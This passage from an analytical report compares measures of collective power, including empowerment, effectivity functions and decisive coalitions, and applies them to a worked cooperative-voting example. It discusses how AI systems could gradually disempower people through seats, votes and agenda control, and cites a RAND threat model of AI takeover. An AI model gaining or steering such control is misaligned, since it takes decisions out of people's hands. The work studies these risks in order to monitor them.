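Acting together is not enough to make people a group agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and carry out a plan, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft or the child had been stuck on a cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change. Its members knowingly go along with those procedures, though not always freely, since a worker may have no other way to avoid starvation.

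Humanity looks more like the people on the beach. Chin and colleagues write that it has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop. But they also give an example of a control loop that worked at this scale. People detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer then began to recover.

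The Montreal Protocol, the treaty behind the ban, has some of the flexibility that Pettit requires. Its member governments meet every year and can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds the governments that voted against it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

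But the members of this group are governments, and most of the people they represent have never heard of the treaty. Its procedures also cover only certain chemicals. The example shows that people can build a group agent with worldwide reach for one purpose, but not that humanity is already an agent.

### Duties without an agent

Some philosophers think that unorganised groups can have duties even if they are not agents. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people, such as strangers in a train carriage who could together stop an assault, can be responsible for failing to act. She also argued that if it is unclear what they should do, they can be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide.

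Lawford-Smith notes that several philosophers assign duties to humanity or to the affluent as a group, although these groups lack features of organised collectives. One of these philosophers, Bill Wringe, thinks humanity as a whole has obligations concerning people's right to subsistence. An obvious objection is that only agents can have obligations, because only agents can respond to them. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe answers by distinguishing the subject of an obligation from its addressees. Humanity may be the subject, but the addressees are individuals, who can respond by doing their part.

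Another objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and a group that is not an agent cannot do anything. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe replies that the objection relies on a version of "ought implies can" that does not suit statements about what people can do together. For example, four neighbours may be able to lift a piano that none could lift alone, without forming a further agent.

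Stephanie Collins takes a more restrictive view in *Group Duties* (2019), arguing that only groups with a decision-making procedure can have duties of their own. In other groups, the duties fall on individuals, who should respond to one another in ways that make the outcome more likely.

Collins's view has the practical advantage of specifying what each neighbour should do. Wringe's more easily explains why leaving the piano where it is would be a failure of all four. For measuring power, it matters whether "they can lift it" means that they would succeed if they coordinated or that they are actually in a position to coordinate. Four neighbours in the same street are usually in that position, but eight billion people usually are not.

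### Ten people in a locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen showed in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) that a group can be unfree even though each of its members is free. In his example, ten people are in a locked room with one key, and nobody happens to try to leave. Any of them could pick up the key, open the door and leave, but the door lets out only one person before it locks for good.

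Each of the ten people is free to leave, because nobody else is about to use the only exit. But each is free only if the others stay, and the ten are not free to leave together. Cohen called this *collective unfreedom*. He thought British workers were in a similar position, because almost any of them might escape wage labour by, say, opening a shop, but there was room for only a few to do so.

We can use empowerment to measure the difference if we calculate it for the group as well as for each person. With an ordinary door, each person can stay or leave, which is 1 bit. The group can produce 2¹⁰ patterns of who stays and who leaves, which is 10 bits. In Cohen's room, each person still has 1 bit while the others stay put. But the group can produce only 11 results, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, so its empowerment is log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits.

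Under the Individualism axiom, Heitzig and Potham make a population's power depend only on individual figures. Their measure averages over the goals other people might have. It would miss this difference if the behaviour model instead predicted that nobody else would try to leave. Suppose each of the other nine is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of getting the key. A person who wants to leave then succeeds about 20 percent of the time. With ζ = 2 and staying and leaving as the two goals, each person's power falls from 1 bit to 0.06. An individual measure can therefore detect collective unfreedom that comes from competition for scarce exits. It was less successful with the petition against the ban on flats, where the families' unused power came from their ability to cooperate.

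The locked room example also shows the limits of helping people individually. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, considers a world in which everyone has an AI representative aligned with them personally. He thinks this would help only at the margin, partly because states, companies and other strategic entities would still pursue their own goals. Similarly, ten loyal assistants could help their owners reach the key faster, but still only one person could get out.

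### Treating everyone as one agent

The calculation for the whole room was an example of joint empowerment. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, used this quantity to train artificial agents for cooperative tasks. They wanted to reward agents for staying responsive to one another, because agents that train together can come to rely on their partners' habits and then fail when a partner changes.

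They began with *transfer empowerment*, which measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action. The number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so they also proposed a measure that is cheaper to calculate:

joint empowerment = max over joint policies of I(all agents' actions; next state).

Van der Heiden and colleagues describe a group's empowerment as the empowerment its agents have collectively "if seen as a single organism". It is never lower than the empowerment of any one member, because the group could always let that member choose and hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. In their experiments, agents that received social empowerment as an extra reward earned higher average returns.

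The assumption that the agents choose together is reasonable during this kind of training, when one program has access to what all of them observe. It is much less reasonable for the 3,000 families who could end the ban on flats with 2,000 signatures. Their joint empowerment over the ban is 1 bit, even if none of them has ever spoken to another. This corrects the individual measure, but it counts power that the families have only if they coordinate, which they may never do.

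The families would have the same joint empowerment if they did not try to coordinate. Suppose each family independently signs with a probability of about two-thirds. The ban then ends about half the time, and anyone who knows who signed knows whether it ended. The signatures carry 1 bit of information about the result, although nobody is steering it. Joint empowerment therefore shows that an outcome depends on what these people do, but not that they control it.

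The formula can also be applied to any set of parts as a group. The biologists and the sea current in the scallop example had a joint empowerment of 1 bit, although they could not have coordinated their actions. If we counted the actions of people and AI systems together, civilisation's joint empowerment could rise while people contributed less and less to it. A modeller interested in humanity should therefore include only human actions in the group and put the AI systems in the transition rule.

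Even then, a figure for everyone can stay the same while some people lose power. In the lending example, the twenty lenders' human managers could all go back to using loan officers tomorrow, so humanity's joint empowerment over credit in the poor district is the same as before the lenders adopted the shared score. The residents, however, have lost most of their own empowerment. In gradual disempowerment, the joint figure might not fall until people could no longer reverse the changes even by all acting together.

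### Treating everyone else as noise

A model by Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, makes nearly the opposite assumption. Each agent tries to control its own future state, and other agents' actions interfere with it like other conversations in a crowded room. Engineers call this arrangement an *interference channel*. In the simplest case, with one quantity for each agent to control, an agent's empowerment in bits is

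½ log₂ (1 + signal / (noise + interference)),

where the signal is the strength of its own effect on its state, measured as a variance.

For example, with a signal of 3 and noise of 1, an agent has ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit, of empowerment. If a second agent adds interference of 2, the first has only ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. If both are in this position, each has half a bit. If one mind instead chose both agents' actions and could observe both states, and each agent pushed the other in the same direction as itself, their joint empowerment would be 2.19 bits, because the pushes that had been noise would reinforce each other. The difference between the separate and joint figures roughly indicates how much coordination could add.

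Shah and colleagues let each agent adjust its probability distribution over actions in response to the others, and repeat this until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution. The agents then act to reach states where their empowerment is higher.

In one simulation, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. When one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright and stay there while the tendon holds the other down. Pendulums of similar strength can both get upright, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant one would. If the right-hand agent instead tries to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum can get upright with motors that would be too weak on their own.

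The other main simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' average heading. If they follow only this tendency, they all end up going the same way, and their average empowerment falls because each agent is less able to take a different direction. When every agent also tries to maximise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 of them try to empower one leader. The leader's empowerment rises, and it moves against the rest, who line up with one another.

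These results show that individual empowerment can produce order without a common plan, and that agreement can reduce that empowerment. But a flock that agrees on a heading may be better able to reach a destination together, and the individual figures do not measure this. Treating others as noise is particularly misleading when they are helping. Each person in the human chain on the beach needs the others to hold on for the rescue to be possible.

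### What a coalition can guarantee

A modeller can calculate what each possible coalition could achieve, instead of assuming that everyone cooperates or that everyone interferes. The game theorists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced *effectivity functions* for this purpose in 1982. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes if its members have a combination of actions that keeps the outcome within that set whatever everyone else does. An effectivity function lists all the sets for which each coalition is effective.

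Any 2,000 of the 3,000 families are effective for ending the ban on flats, because the others cannot cancel their signatures. Any 1,001 are effective for keeping it, because if they refuse to sign, at most 1,999 families can sign. No single family is effective for either outcome.

The lenders example shows how demanding a guarantee can be. Earlier, any five lenders could raise the district's approval rate above 10 percent by going back to loan officers, if the others kept using the score. If lenders could also refuse every applicant, five lenders using officers would guarantee only 7.5 percent, and it would take seven to guarantee 10.5 percent. Oberman's guaranteed value relies on the same worst-case reasoning.

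In 2002 the logician Marc Pauly turned these ideas into *coalition logic*, in which [C]φ means that coalition C can make the statement φ true. One of its rules is that if two coalitions share no members, and one can make φ true and the other can make ψ true, then together they can make both true. For example, if one group of officials can keep a border crossing open and a separate group can keep its lights on, together they can keep it open and lit.

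What a coalition can achieve also depends on whether it sees the others' choices before acting. Game theorists use one effectivity function for a coalition that sees them first, like the regulator in Ashby's game, and another for one that has to choose without seeing them.

In the standard models of coalition logic, the players' choices settle the outcome, so the coalition of all players can bring about anything the model allows. If humans are the only players, humanity is powerful by definition. It is more informative to include AI systems as players and ask what all humans together could secure whatever those systems do. But this treats AI systems that are following their owners' instructions as if they might all turn hostile at once. Neither approach measures whether people could organise.

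### Decisive coalitions and AI

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) apply coalitions to the loss of human influence. Their report for the American research institute RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. A minimal decisive coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left.

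In the model, people can lose agency in three ways. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems influence which options reach the human decision-makers.

A hypothetical nine-seat board that decides by majority illustrates the measures. Any five members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are 126 such coalitions. If the board shrinks to three people, the minimal size falls from five to two, which is disenfranchisement even though every member is still human. In the next table, the board still has nine seats, but AI systems hold some of them.

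| AI seats | Minimal coalitions that are all human | Minimal coalitions that are all AI | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 56 | 0 | 89% |
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 78% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 44% |

The average human share falls steadily, but the number of all-human coalitions drops most at the start, when the humans can still outvote the AI by a wide margin. The fifth AI seat matters most, because after it the humans can no longer win without AI support. A regulator who looked only at the average might miss this threshold. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and these minimums would need to reflect the voting rule.

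Whoever controls the agenda can decide the outcome of a vote without changing any of these numbers. Suppose three people rank three policies as follows: the first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. They vote by majority between two policies, then between the winner and the third. If an AI system schedules A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it schedules B against C first, the final winner is A, and if it schedules A against C first, the final winner is B. The AI has no vote but can choose any of the three results, which gives it 1.58 bits of empowerment. Any two people still form a decisive coalition.

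Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives three reasons people might not recover from it. The AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex.

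However, a single minimal coalition does not by itself mean that AI is in charge. If nine people can act only unanimously, their one minimal decisive coalition contains all nine. *Arrovian juntas* proves that a class of voting systems based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work always has a smallest decisive set when there are at least three options. In one of its examples, the set contains two of the three voters. So we learn little from the number of minimal coalitions unless we also know their size and who belongs to them.

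Membership can also be misleading, because a board member who approves every AI recommendation without reading it still counts as human, and an AI system that votes exactly as its owner instructs still counts as AI. Boudreaux suggests other signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Both could improve on a count of seats, but many of the changes in gradual disempowerment happen in markets, where there may be no vote or board. To find the decisive coalitions among the lenders, for instance, someone would first have to model what each combination of lenders could do to the district's credit.

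### Many majorities instead of one people

The three people with conflicting rankings have no single collective preference, because whichever policy they chose, a majority would replace it with another. Critics of democracy have used such results to argue that "the will of the people" is meaningless, and that the people therefore cannot rule. The political theorist Sean Ingham replies in *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019) that popular control can consist of the control that many overlapping majorities have over the same decisions, so it does not require a unified people with one will.

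Roughly, a majority has control in this sense if policy would follow its members' preferences whenever they agreed and cared enough about the matter. Any two of the three voters form a majority. If any two came to prefer B to both alternatives, B would win in whatever order they voted. Every pair therefore has some control, although the pairs overlap and cannot all get their way at once.

This separates two kinds of agenda control that the RAND model groups together. An AI that only chooses the order of the votes can exploit people's disagreements, but loses its influence over the result once two of them agree on a favourite. An AI that keeps B off the agenda can stop B from winning even if everyone prefers it, especially if nobody knows B is possible.

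Ingham's account also relies less on explicit coordination than joint empowerment does. A government that wants to win the next election may respond to a widely shared demand before anyone starts a petition. But this works only if officials can find out what people want and have a reason to respond. The 3,000 families' shared wish to end the ban gives them no control if each expects the others not to sign and no official is paying attention.

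The test for gradual disempowerment would be whether policy still changes when large groups of people change their minds. A majority could fail this test long before AI systems took any seats on a board, if the government no longer needed the majority's votes, work or taxes. A majority could also pass the test while AI systems shaped the preferences that the government was following. Detecting this influence would require a model of how people form their preferences, which neither an effectivity function nor a count of decisive coalitions provides.

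## A worked example comparing the measures

Suppose that the 101 residents of a housing cooperative vote every year on whether to keep or dismiss the company that manages their building. Each has one vote, and the majority decides. Some residents tire of the annual vote and let automated assistants vote for them, and the assistants always vote to keep the company. At first nobody uses an assistant, then 30 residents do, and later 51. The model and its figures were created for this report, so the arithmetic is shown step by step for readers to check.

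Ana is a resident who still casts her own vote. Her power depends on how the others behave. In the simplest model of their behaviour, every other resident who still votes decides by tossing a fair coin.

### From 101 voters to 50

With no assistants, Ana's vote changes the result only if the other 100 residents split evenly. Their coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes, of which 100!/(50! × 50!) are even splits, so the chance of an even split is 0.0796. Otherwise the result is settled without her and is equally likely to be yes or no. Yes therefore wins with probability 0.9204/2 + 0.0796 = 0.5398 if she votes yes, and 0.9204/2 = 0.4602 if she votes no.

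Because the two choices are symmetric, her vote carries the most information about the result if she votes each way half the time. The uncertainty about the result is then 1 bit. Knowing her vote reduces it to H(0.5398) = 0.9954 bits, so her empowerment is 0.0046 bits.

With 30 assistants, yes needs 21 more votes from the 71 residents who still vote. Ana's vote changes the result if exactly 20 of the other 70 vote yes, which has a probability of 70!/(20! × 50!)/2⁷⁰, or 0.000137. No wins with probability 0.000220 if she votes no and 0.000083 if she votes yes. Her empowerment is 0.00002 bits, which she reaches by voting no about 46 percent of the time. With 51 assistants, yes always wins and her empowerment is 0.

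| | No assistants | 30 assistants | 51 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana's vote changes the result | 0.0796 | 0.00014 | 0 |
| Ana's empowerment | 0.0046 bits | 0.00002 bits | 0 bits |
| Joint empowerment of residents who still vote | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Smallest group of residents that can guarantee a no | 51 of 101 | 51 of 71 (72%) | None |
| Ana's goal-attainment power (ζ = 2, no discounting) | −0.78 bits | −0.0002 bits | 0 bits |

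Ana's empowerment has fallen by more than 99 percent by the time there are 30 assistants. Joint empowerment stays at 1 bit until the 51st assistant arrives and then drops to 0, so it gives no early warning. The smallest group of residents that can guarantee a no stays at 51, but it makes up a growing share of the remaining residents, which gives a more gradual warning. With 50 assistants, all 51 remaining residents would have to agree.

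POWER falls along with empowerment. If Ana's scores for the two results are random numbers between 0 and 1, her POWER is 0.5 plus a sixth of the chance that her vote changes the result. Her POWER starts at 0.513, then falls to 0.50002 and then to 0.5.

If we count the assistants as voters, any 51 of the 101 votes form a minimal decisive coalition in all three situations. The number and size of these coalitions therefore stay the same, but their composition changes, which Moon and Boudreaux also propose tracking. With 30 assistants, only about one minimal coalition in 890 billion consists entirely of residents, and with 51 assistants none does. The 30-assistant figure makes the residents' loss of influence look nearly complete, although 51 of the 71 residents could still dismiss the company. Moon and Boudreaux's end state of a single minimal coalition does not occur even when the residents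 have lost all their influence.

### Why goal-attainment power rises

Ana's two possible goals are a yes and a no, and she pursues each by voting for it. With no assistants, she attains either goal with probability 0.5398. Her goal-attainment power is

log₂ (0.5398² + 0.5398²) = log₂ 0.5828 = −0.78 bits.

With 30 assistants, she attains a yes with probability 0.99992 and a no with probability 0.00022. The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.9998, which gives a measured power of −0.0002 bits. With 51 assistants, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so her measured power rises to log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though she no longer has any influence on the outcome.

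This happens because the formula scores reliable results higher, giving a person −1 bit if a yes-or-no result is pure chance and 0 bits if it is fixed. Ana's result starts close to pure chance and ends up fixed. Heitzig and Potham suggest that when a result is pure chance, "nature" could be seen as having all the power. In the cooperative, however, nature consists of Ana's neighbours, whose votes look like chance only from her position.

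The rise depends on the exponent ζ. The last situation scores higher than the first if

2 × 0.5398^ζ < 1,

which is true when ζ is greater than log 2/log (1/0.5398), or about 1.12. If ζ is 1, the formula does register the loss, because Ana's power falls from log₂ 1.0796, or 0.11 bits, to 0. But Heitzig and Potham's axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, so only values between 1 and 1.12 satisfy the axioms and also register the loss. That range narrows as the electorate grows. With a million and one voters, it ends at about 1.001.

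The current version of the measure also requires the present situation to fulfil at least one goal. Adding the goal "the vote has not happened yet" meets this requirement and adds 1 to each sum. Ana's power is then 0.66 bits with no assistants, almost 1 bit with 30 and exactly 1 bit with 51. The order and the threshold of 1.12 stay the same.

Combining everyone's figures does not help. With the original two goals, ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the power of all 101 residents as a population rises from −7.44 bits with no assistants to −6.66 bits with 51.

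Guaranteed value can rise too. Suppose Ana wants a yes and values it at 1, and we assume the other residents might act together against her. Her guaranteed value is 0 at first, because the others could all vote no, but it rises to 1 with 51 assistants. If she wants a no, it stays at 0.

### Who gains the residents' influence

No single assistant has noticeable power either. The first assistant to arrive had a 0.0796 chance of changing the result, the same as any resident. When there are 30 assistants, each has a chance of about 0.0002. When there are 51, one of them can change the result by switching to no only if all 50 remaining residents also vote no, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. An inspector who tested the assistants one at a time would therefore find less cause for concern each year as they spread.

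But suppose the management company sets all 51 assistants. It can secure either a yes or a no by setting them all that way, so its empowerment is 1 bit. None of Ana's figures shows this, because the transition rule for her includes only the setting the company actually chose. To find the hidden holder of power, an investigator would have to ask who can change the settings and whether one decision changes them all.

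The company would have almost as much power with only 30 assistants. If it set them to yes, it would lose only if 20 or fewer of the 71 residents voted yes, which has a probability of 0.00015. It would have the same probability of losing if it set them to no. Its empowerment is therefore 1 − H(0.00015), or 0.998 bits, although any 51 residents could outvote it by acting together. The residents' joint empowerment is still 1 bit, so these figures are not shares of a fixed total.

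Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, describe a similar advantage from voting as a bloc. In their examples with nine voters who each decide by coin flip, joining a bloc generally raises a voter's chance of casting a decisive vote and lowers the chances of voters outside it. The average chance across all voters is highest under a simple majority vote without blocs.

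### Assistants that follow the residents

The result reverses if all 51 assistants instead copy the majority of the 50 residents who still vote, flipping a single shared coin if those residents tie. Joint empowerment is then 1 bit, and any 26 of the 50 can guarantee a no. An adoption count is the same for these assistants as for the ones that always vote yes.

Ana's vote now changes the result with probability 0.112, and her empowerment is 0.0091 bits, about twice what it was before anyone used an assistant. She has gained because 51 of her neighbours no longer vote. The residents still control the building as a group, but they share that control less equally because those 51 neighbours have 0 empowerment over the result.

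Goal-attainment power ranks the two rules the wrong way round. With the copying assistants, Ana attains each goal with probability 0.556, which gives her −0.69 bits. Each neighbour who has stopped voting has a 50% chance of attaining each goal, which gives −1 bit. With assistants that always vote yes, everyone has 0 bits. An AI system that used this measure to choose between the two rules would favour the one that ignores the residents.

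### If the neighbours are not coins

Large elections are usually much less close than they would be if people voted by independent coin flips. With a million such voters, the margin would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip assumption on American and European election results and rejected it. Under that assumption, a voter's chance of being decisive would halve whenever the electorate quadrupled, but in the data it fell to roughly a quarter.

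A simple model in which the residents share a mood reproduces this pattern. Suppose each votes yes with probability p, which depends on how the company has performed that year and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every number of yes votes among the other 100 residents is then equally likely, so Ana's vote changes the result one time in 101.

| With a shared mood | No assistants | 30 assistants | 51 assistants |
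|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ana's vote changes the result | 1/101 | 1/71 | 0 |
| Chance of a no if Ana votes no | 51/101 | 21/71 | 0 |
| Ana's empowerment | 0.00007 bits | 0.00017 bits | 0 bits |
| Ana's goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) | −0.97 bits | −0.73 bits | 0 bits |

Ana's empowerment now more than doubles when the first 30 assistants arrive, because fewer people are voting and a close result is still reasonably likely. The fall in the first table therefore depended on the coin model. But with either behaviour model, a resident who wants a no result becomes less likely to get it, and Ana's empowerment ends at 0.

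Goal-attainment power still rises throughout, so the better behaviour model does not correct it. The last situation now outranks the first at any exponent above about 1.01, rather than 1.12, so the measure would show the loss over an even narrower range of exponents.

A shared mood also makes it easier to mistake correlation for influence. Grimmett, in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, notes that two definitions of a voter's influence agree when votes are independent but not in general. The first is the chance that her vote changes the result. The second is the difference between how often yes wins when she votes yes and how often it wins when she votes no. With no assistants, yes wins 75 percent of the time when Ana votes yes and 25 percent when she votes no, a difference of 50 percentage points, but her vote changes the result only about 1 percent of the time. Most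 of the difference arises because whatever persuades her usually persuades her neighbours too. Someone who estimated her power from past votes alone would greatly overstate it.

### Richer goals and the purpose of a measure

Under one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, goals that Ana can attain equally well in every situation do not affect the ranking, so adding them would not answer a defender of goal-attainment power who objects that two goals are too few. Adding more decisions could make the problem worse. If the cooperative held ten separate votes of this kind, and each goal specified a result for all ten, Ana's power would rise from −7.8 bits to 0.

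Adding goals about a person's own part in the vote can help. Suppose the list also includes "my vote counts as a yes" and "my vote counts as a no". A resident who hands their vote over to an assistant can no longer attain the second, so their power falls from log₂ 2.58, or 1.37 bits, to 1 bit. Ana can still attain both, so hers rises from 1.37 to 1.58 bits. With the longer list, the measure reflects what Ana's neighbours gave up but not what she lost as a result.

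A better fix is to use Heitzig and Potham's alternative, collective power, calculated here for the residents who still vote. At first, these residents can together secure either a yes or a no, so their goal-attainment power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. It is still 1 bit with 30 assistants and 0 bits with 51. Like joint empowerment, this measure assumes that the residents can coordinate. It also doesn't fall until there are 51 assistants, so it can't be used as an early warning.

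Heitzig and Potham also built their measure to guide an AI system's choices, and such a system might have better options than either kind of assistant. For example, if it could arrange for each resident to choose a manager for their own flat, everyone would have 1 bit. The wrong ranking would then do no harm, because neither voting rule would be the best option. The ranking would still matter for decisions that people have to make together, such as whether to replace the roof. Heitzig and Potham recommend that an AI system not maximise their measure fully, partly because it probably misses some aspects of power.

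Their preference for reliability is reasonable in many other settings. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. The person benefited from more reliable access to more places. A vote is different because other people's freedom to choose makes the result unpredictable for any one person.

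Moon and Boudreaux's measures are meant to monitor changes over time, so a fair test uses the whole sequence rather than one year's vote. The required share of residents rises from half to 72 percent before control disappears, which would give a regulator time to act. Empowerment would be a less dependable warning, because Ana's falls or rises at that stage depending on the behaviour model.

### What the model leaves out

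None of these figures would reflect a change in what the residents want. Suppose the assistants also send out cheerful reports about the company until everyone prefers to keep it. The residents then get the result they want every year, and the figures for 51 assistants stay the same. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* would count at least some changes of this kind as disempowerment, because it includes cultural drift away from human origins under that term.

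Residents can also lose influence without giving up their votes. In an interview with RAND, Boudreaux said he sets out his own ideas before consulting an AI model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. If 51 residents voted for themselves but always accepted a recommendation to vote yes, Ana's empowerment would be 0, just as it is with 51 assistants. The joint empowerment of all 101 residents would still be 1 bit, because the 51 could vote differently.

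The model also does not include whether residents could take their votes back. If they could cancel their assistants before the next vote, a model that included this action would give all 101 residents a joint empowerment of 1 bit, even with 51 assistants in use. But the residents might no longer know how to judge a management contract. MIT describes a model in which very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, which erodes a community's shared knowledge and can lead to a tipping point. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. The cooperative could do this by switching off the assistants for one year and seeing whether the residents could find and compare other companies.
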